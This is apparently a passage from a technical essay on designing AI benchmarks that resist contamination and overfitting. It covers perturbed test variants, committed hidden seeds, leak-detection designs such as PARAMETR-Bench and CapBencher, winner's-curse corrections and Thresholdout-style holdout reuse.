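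A model can be familiar with a project without having memorised the test. In one task, the agent was familiar enough with Django's vocabulary to go straight to the right files, and it solved the original in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it took 217 actions to arrive at the same fix. Someone who wants help with Django itself benefits from this familiarity, so the lower score is misleading for them. For a company with private code, the score on the disguised version is probably the better guide, because a model cannot have learned that code in advance.

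The models in this experiment do not include any developer's strongest system of late 2026, and the newest ones in the irrelevant-clause replication date from early in the year. For the strongest models, a small fall would be hard to interpret. By the expected-score formula, the fall from a fully leaked test to fresh variants is

(1 − p)(1 − t),

where p is the share of items that the model solves by ability and t is the carry-over. With p = 0.60 and the carry-over of 0.93 that Yang and colleagues' results imply for reworded GSM8K questions, the fall is only 2.8 points, even though the leak has raised the original score by 40. If p = 0.95, the fall cannot exceed 5 points whatever the carry-over. That is less than the 5.6 points that a test built from 100 templates needs to detect a fall at 80% accuracy, and although scores near the ceiling vary less, a modest amount of carry-over would still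 hide the leak. An evaluator who finds no significant fall in a strong model has therefore learned little about whether it trained on the test.

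## How much of the schedule must stay hidden, and when to draw it

An evaluator learns little from a small fall in a strong model's score, so preventing overfitting is more useful than looking for it afterwards. Prevention mostly means secrecy, which makes results harder for outsiders to check. The three views imply different amounts of secrecy. If random variation is enough, the evaluator only has to hide the seed. If carry-over is the main danger, the questions themselves must be new. If developers train on published families, part of the family must stay hidden too.

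### Four designs

| Design | What a developer can still learn | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen public set of variants | Every question and answer | Everything, since they can read each item and rerun any available model |
| Public generator, new seed each run | The whole family, with unlimited practice material, but not the next questions | Everything, if whoever ran the test publishes the seed |
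| Private seed, published afterwards | The whole family, plus any questions that reach its servers during the run | The method at once, and the questions after the run |
| Private family | The general subject, plus whatever it can infer from questions that reach its servers | The description and any sample items, but not the scores |

A frozen public set is the easiest to memorise. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests on base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. When researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one HumanEval task, it solved the task and then recited the next ones in their published order. Counting only complete matches of question and answer, they recovered 9.1% of HumanEval from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% from Hy3-preview-Base. These are minimum figures, since a model may have memorised items it does not recite.

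A public generator prevents this, but the person who runs the test also picks the seed. Suppose a developer tries 20 seeds on a 500-item test and publishes the best result. For a model that averages 70%, with a correlation of 0.5 between its results on variants of the same item, the standard deviation between draws is √(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 / 500), or 1.45 points. The best of 20 draws will be about 1.87 standard deviations above average, or 2.7 points.

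An evaluator who keeps the seed private until every model has been submitted takes this choice away from developers. Outsiders then need assurance that the evaluator did not change the seed after seeing the results. The evaluator can provide it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the seed in advance. Nobody can work out a long random seed from its hash, but anyone can check the seed against the hash once the evaluator reveals it. A short seed offers no protection, because a developer with the generator could try every possible seed.

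### What outsiders need to see

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommend hiding a test's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, and the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps the SAT's questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

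They contrast this with SEAL, a set of leaderboards run by Scale AI, which also supplies training data to AI developers. The questions are private, so outside researchers cannot confirm the results or examine the errors, and Scale's training data may resemble its tests. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, comes closer to the recommendation. Its scored items stay hidden, but the developers describe how they write and mark them. They also plan to release 10 to 20 unused grammar items per language as samples.

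There are reasons both to publish a perturbation family and to hide it. Outsiders need to know the family to judge whether the variants are fair, but developers can prepare for a known list, as Mintun and colleagues' experiments with image corruptions showed. Truong and colleagues describe a possible compromise from economics. In a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of weights will determine the reward, but not which one. The worker then has to spread effort over all the tasks.

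An evaluator could likewise publish ten kinds of perturbation and announce that three, drawn in secret, will count. A developer would have to train on all ten, and such broad training carried over better in the image experiments. However, the economic result depends on its assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily. Truong and colleagues also acknowledge that openness can be better when preparing for a test brings real improvement. They support hybrid tests with theory and five case studies, but have not measured how much these tests reduce overfitting by developers.

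### PARAMETR-Bench: leaking some seeds on purpose

A particle physicist released *PARAMETR-Bench* in 2026 as a proof of concept, to test whether a leak of particular seeds can be detected. It has four physics tasks in which an AI agent analyses images, tables and text files. In one, the agent works out the mass of an unknown particle from simulated detector readings. The generator draws a new mass for each seed, so remembering the properties of real particles does not help.

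Grading such tasks is difficult because the right answer to every step changes with the data. The framework uses grading rules with blanks, which its developer calls metarubrics. Under one rule, the agent must find the redshift of a given galaxy (how far its light has shifted towards red) to within a set tolerance. The program that generates the data also fills in the galaxy's name and the correct value. For one galaxy, the answer must lie between 0.02928 and 0.03028. This keeps the rules consistent with the data, but an error in the generator produces a matching error in the grading.

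The developer published the inputs and completed grading rules for seeds 10, 11, 12 and 13 at the hardest setting, hoping that future models would train on them, and kept a second set of seeds private. A later model that scores much higher on the public seeds than on the private ones has probably trained on the published files. In May 2026 four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on both sets as a baseline. The project has not yet reported a comparison on later models, and the developer planned to return to it after about a year.

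Four seeds are enough to detect only a large gap. Each run involves about 1,900 yes-or-no criteria, and if these were independent, a gap of about 3 points would be significant. But they are not independent, because an agent that misreads an image early will also fail many later criteria. It is safer to count each run of one task with one seed as a single result, which gives 16 results per set. The table shows the detectable gap for three assumed standard deviations between seeds of the same task, all in percentage points.

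| Standard deviation between seeds | Smallest significant gap | True gap that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 21 |
| 30 | 22 | 31 |

With the middle value, detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time would take about 250 results per set, or 63 seeds per task. The baseline runs help a little because they can show whether the private seeds happened to be harder.

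The developer would count finding no gap as evidence that the framework resists contamination. That evidence would be weak with so few seeds, and there may be no gap simply because no developer has used the files. The comparison cannot detect a model trained on the public generator, since that training would raise its scores on both sets.

### The best of many systems

Even when the schedule is hidden, the highest of many scores tends to be too high because of luck. Suppose 100 equally good systems each take a test of 1,000 independent items and have a 70% chance of passing each one. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.45 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner scores about 73.6%, which is 3.6 points too high. Real systems tend to fail on the same items, which makes the error smaller. If any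 two systems' results on an item have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's score is about 2.6 points too high.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this error for 14 benchmarks. For each, they repeatedly drew a random sample of the tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the result to the size of the full test. The leader's score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, and the largest errors came from tests with 50 tasks.

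On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check their method, the researchers ranked models on half of each test and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the winner from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It does not correct for contamination or for developers who publish selectively. Private tests need the correction as much as public ones because the error comes from sampling. Halving that error takes about four times as many tasks.

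Drawing new variants removes only part of the expected error in the winner's score, because some of the winner's luck comes from the base items. The test may happen to contain more questions on subjects the winner does well on, and new numbers or wordings do not change the subjects. If the correlation between results on two variants of the same item is 0.5, half of the 3.6-point error remains after a new draw, and if it is 0.8, about 2.9 points remain. The expected error falls to zero only if the evaluator tests the winner on new base items.

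Developers face the same problem when they search for the best prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates and splitting a separate pool of items many times, using one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In the paper's main experiments, a candidate that scores 80% gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 60%. The reported figure is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which may differ from the performance of the prompt a developer would use.

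Few benchmarks account for any of this. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Adding noise to reported scores

A developer can also overfit to hidden items by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout, designed to prevent this. The analyst can access the hidden data, known as the holdout, only through Thresholdout, which handles each submission as follows.

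1. It calculates the submission's score on the public training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

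The threshold itself also varies at random, so that an analyst cannot locate the holdout score by trial and error.

In one experiment, the training set and the holdout each had 10,000 records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the label more than 50% of the time. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. An ordinary holdout gave an accuracy of over 63%, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate. In a second experiment, where 20 attributes really were related to the label, Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

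To use the method with a perturbation schedule, an evaluator could replace the training score with the score on public variants, because the proof allows any source for the first estimate. But by the proof's formula, answering 100 submissions to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million hidden items, even with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues' experiments used settings that the proof does not cover. On a 500-item test, the method would limit what developers learn from their scores, but without a useful guarantee. It also doesn't protect against a developer who can read the questions.

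Competition organisers usually round scores or limit how often a team may submit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that these rules have little theory behind them. Their own leaderboard algorithm has proven accuracy and also worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

### A public test with a built-in alarm

*CapBencher*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, randomises the answer key instead. Each question has several correct answers, but the published key accepts only one, chosen at random. If a test asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all correct, but the key might accept only 17. On questions like this, even a perfect model would match the key only about a quarter of the time. A model that does much better has almost certainly had access to the key. The researchers report that the method detected overfitting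 accurately across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions with two correct answers each, a perfect model that has not seen the key scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and has about a 5% chance of exceeding 52.6%. If an evaluator tests 100 such models, about five will exceed that threshold by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 near 5%, the evaluator must raise the threshold to 55.2%.

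The alarm is much more sensitive for strong models. If a model can solve a share p of the questions and has memorised the key for a share c, it scores c + (1 − c) × p/2 on average. A perfect solver reaches 52.6% after memorising about 5% of the key, but a model that solves 60% of the questions must memorise about 32%. *CapBencher* is therefore most useful for models whose scores on variants are hardest to interpret. It can still miss a developer who knows the limit and stays below it.

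The method also makes the test less precise. Two models that would score 80% and 70% on an ordinary test score 40% and 35% with two correct answers per question. The gap halves while the noise grows slightly, so it takes about five times as many questions to tell the models apart with the same confidence.

### The costs of running a hidden schedule

Scores from different draws, like those from different LiveBench editions, are hard to compare unless the evaluator retests the old models. Testing 20 models on 500 items for each of four draws a year takes 40,000 runs. The evaluator can reduce this by running only a few anchor models on both the old and new draws, then using their average change in score to estimate how much harder the new draw is. This works only if the new draw is harder by about the same amount for every model.

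*TRUCE* (2024) points out that testing a model on its developer's servers exposes the questions, and that even a developer acting in good faith may have trouble recognising them among its users' queries. According to Truong and colleagues, SEAL therefore excludes models that may already have seen its questions in this way.

Randomising helps because a variant the developer has stored is useless once the evaluator retires it. But a developer who compares stored versions of the same item from several editions can see which parts change and reconstruct the template. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) offers a stronger remedy, in which the developer's model and the evaluator's questions are sent over encrypted connections to a temporary, hardware-encrypted environment. Neither side has to give its material to the other, but the developer has to cooperate.

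Published results can also leak questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) stored only hashes of the questions from a restricted test, but a search of its data before release found 5,669 matches to fragments of the questions in 198 files, because the models had restated the questions in their written reasoning. The paper released the derived results openly and restricted access to the transcripts. Questions can leak through a judge model too, so *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture, requires users to run the judge themselves or use a service that guarantees not to train on its inputs.

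To reproduce a result later, an outsider needs the seed and the same versions of the generator's code, the difficulty settings, the judge model and the tested model as in the original run.

### A schedule for a 500-item test

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank 20 models on 500 questions, and a program can calculate the answer to any variant. The evaluator could proceed as follows.

| Step | Reason |
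|---|---|
| Write a template for each question and try variants on a model whose training ended before the questions existed | Low fidelity would make the variants a different test |
| Assign 300 questions at random to a main set and 200 to a reserve | The winner's luck on the main set does not affect its score on the reserve |
| Publish the main set's generator, one fixed variant of each main question and nine kinds of perturbation, and keep a tenth kind secret | Outsiders can inspect the method, and the secret kind tests robustness beyond the published list |
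| Publish the hash of a long random seed | The evaluator cannot change the seed later |
| Once developers have fixed their model versions, combine the seed with the result of a public lottery | Neither side can choose a favourable draw |
| Draw one new variant of each main question and use it for every model | Further variants of the same question add little information, and a shared draw makes models easier to compare |
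| Test all the models in the same week, in isolation from the internet | Developers have no time to train on stored questions, and agents cannot look up answers |
| Also run the fixed public variants | A higher score on these suggests a leak |
| Report main scores to the nearest whole point and allow each developer one entry per edition | Extra decimals would be noise, and frequent feedback helps developers tune to the test |
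| Run the top five models on the reserve, once with the published perturbations and once with the secret kind | The reserve gives the winner a fair score, and comparing the five shows which models lose most on the unfamiliar change |
| Publish the seed, move the reserve questions into the next main set and write 200 new ones | Outsiders can check the main results, and the next winner faces unseen questions |

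The evaluator should take the ranking from the main set and use the reserve only to report scores. If the five finalists were equally good and their results independent, ranking them again on 200 questions would overstate the top score by about 3.8 points.

Testing 20 models on two versions of 300 questions takes 12,000 runs, and testing five on two versions of 200 takes another 2,000. The 200 new questions for the next edition would cost about $54,000 at GPQA's prices. Generating them at the price Islam and colleagues paid would cost about $56, plus 80 hours of expert checking.

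The leak test is more sensitive than the one in *PARAMETR-Bench* because it uses 300 different questions instead of 16 combinations of task and seed. For a model that scores 70%, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same question, a gap of about 5 points is statistically significant. The winner's score on the reserve has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test can identify a group of leading models but often not the best one. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 reserve questions.
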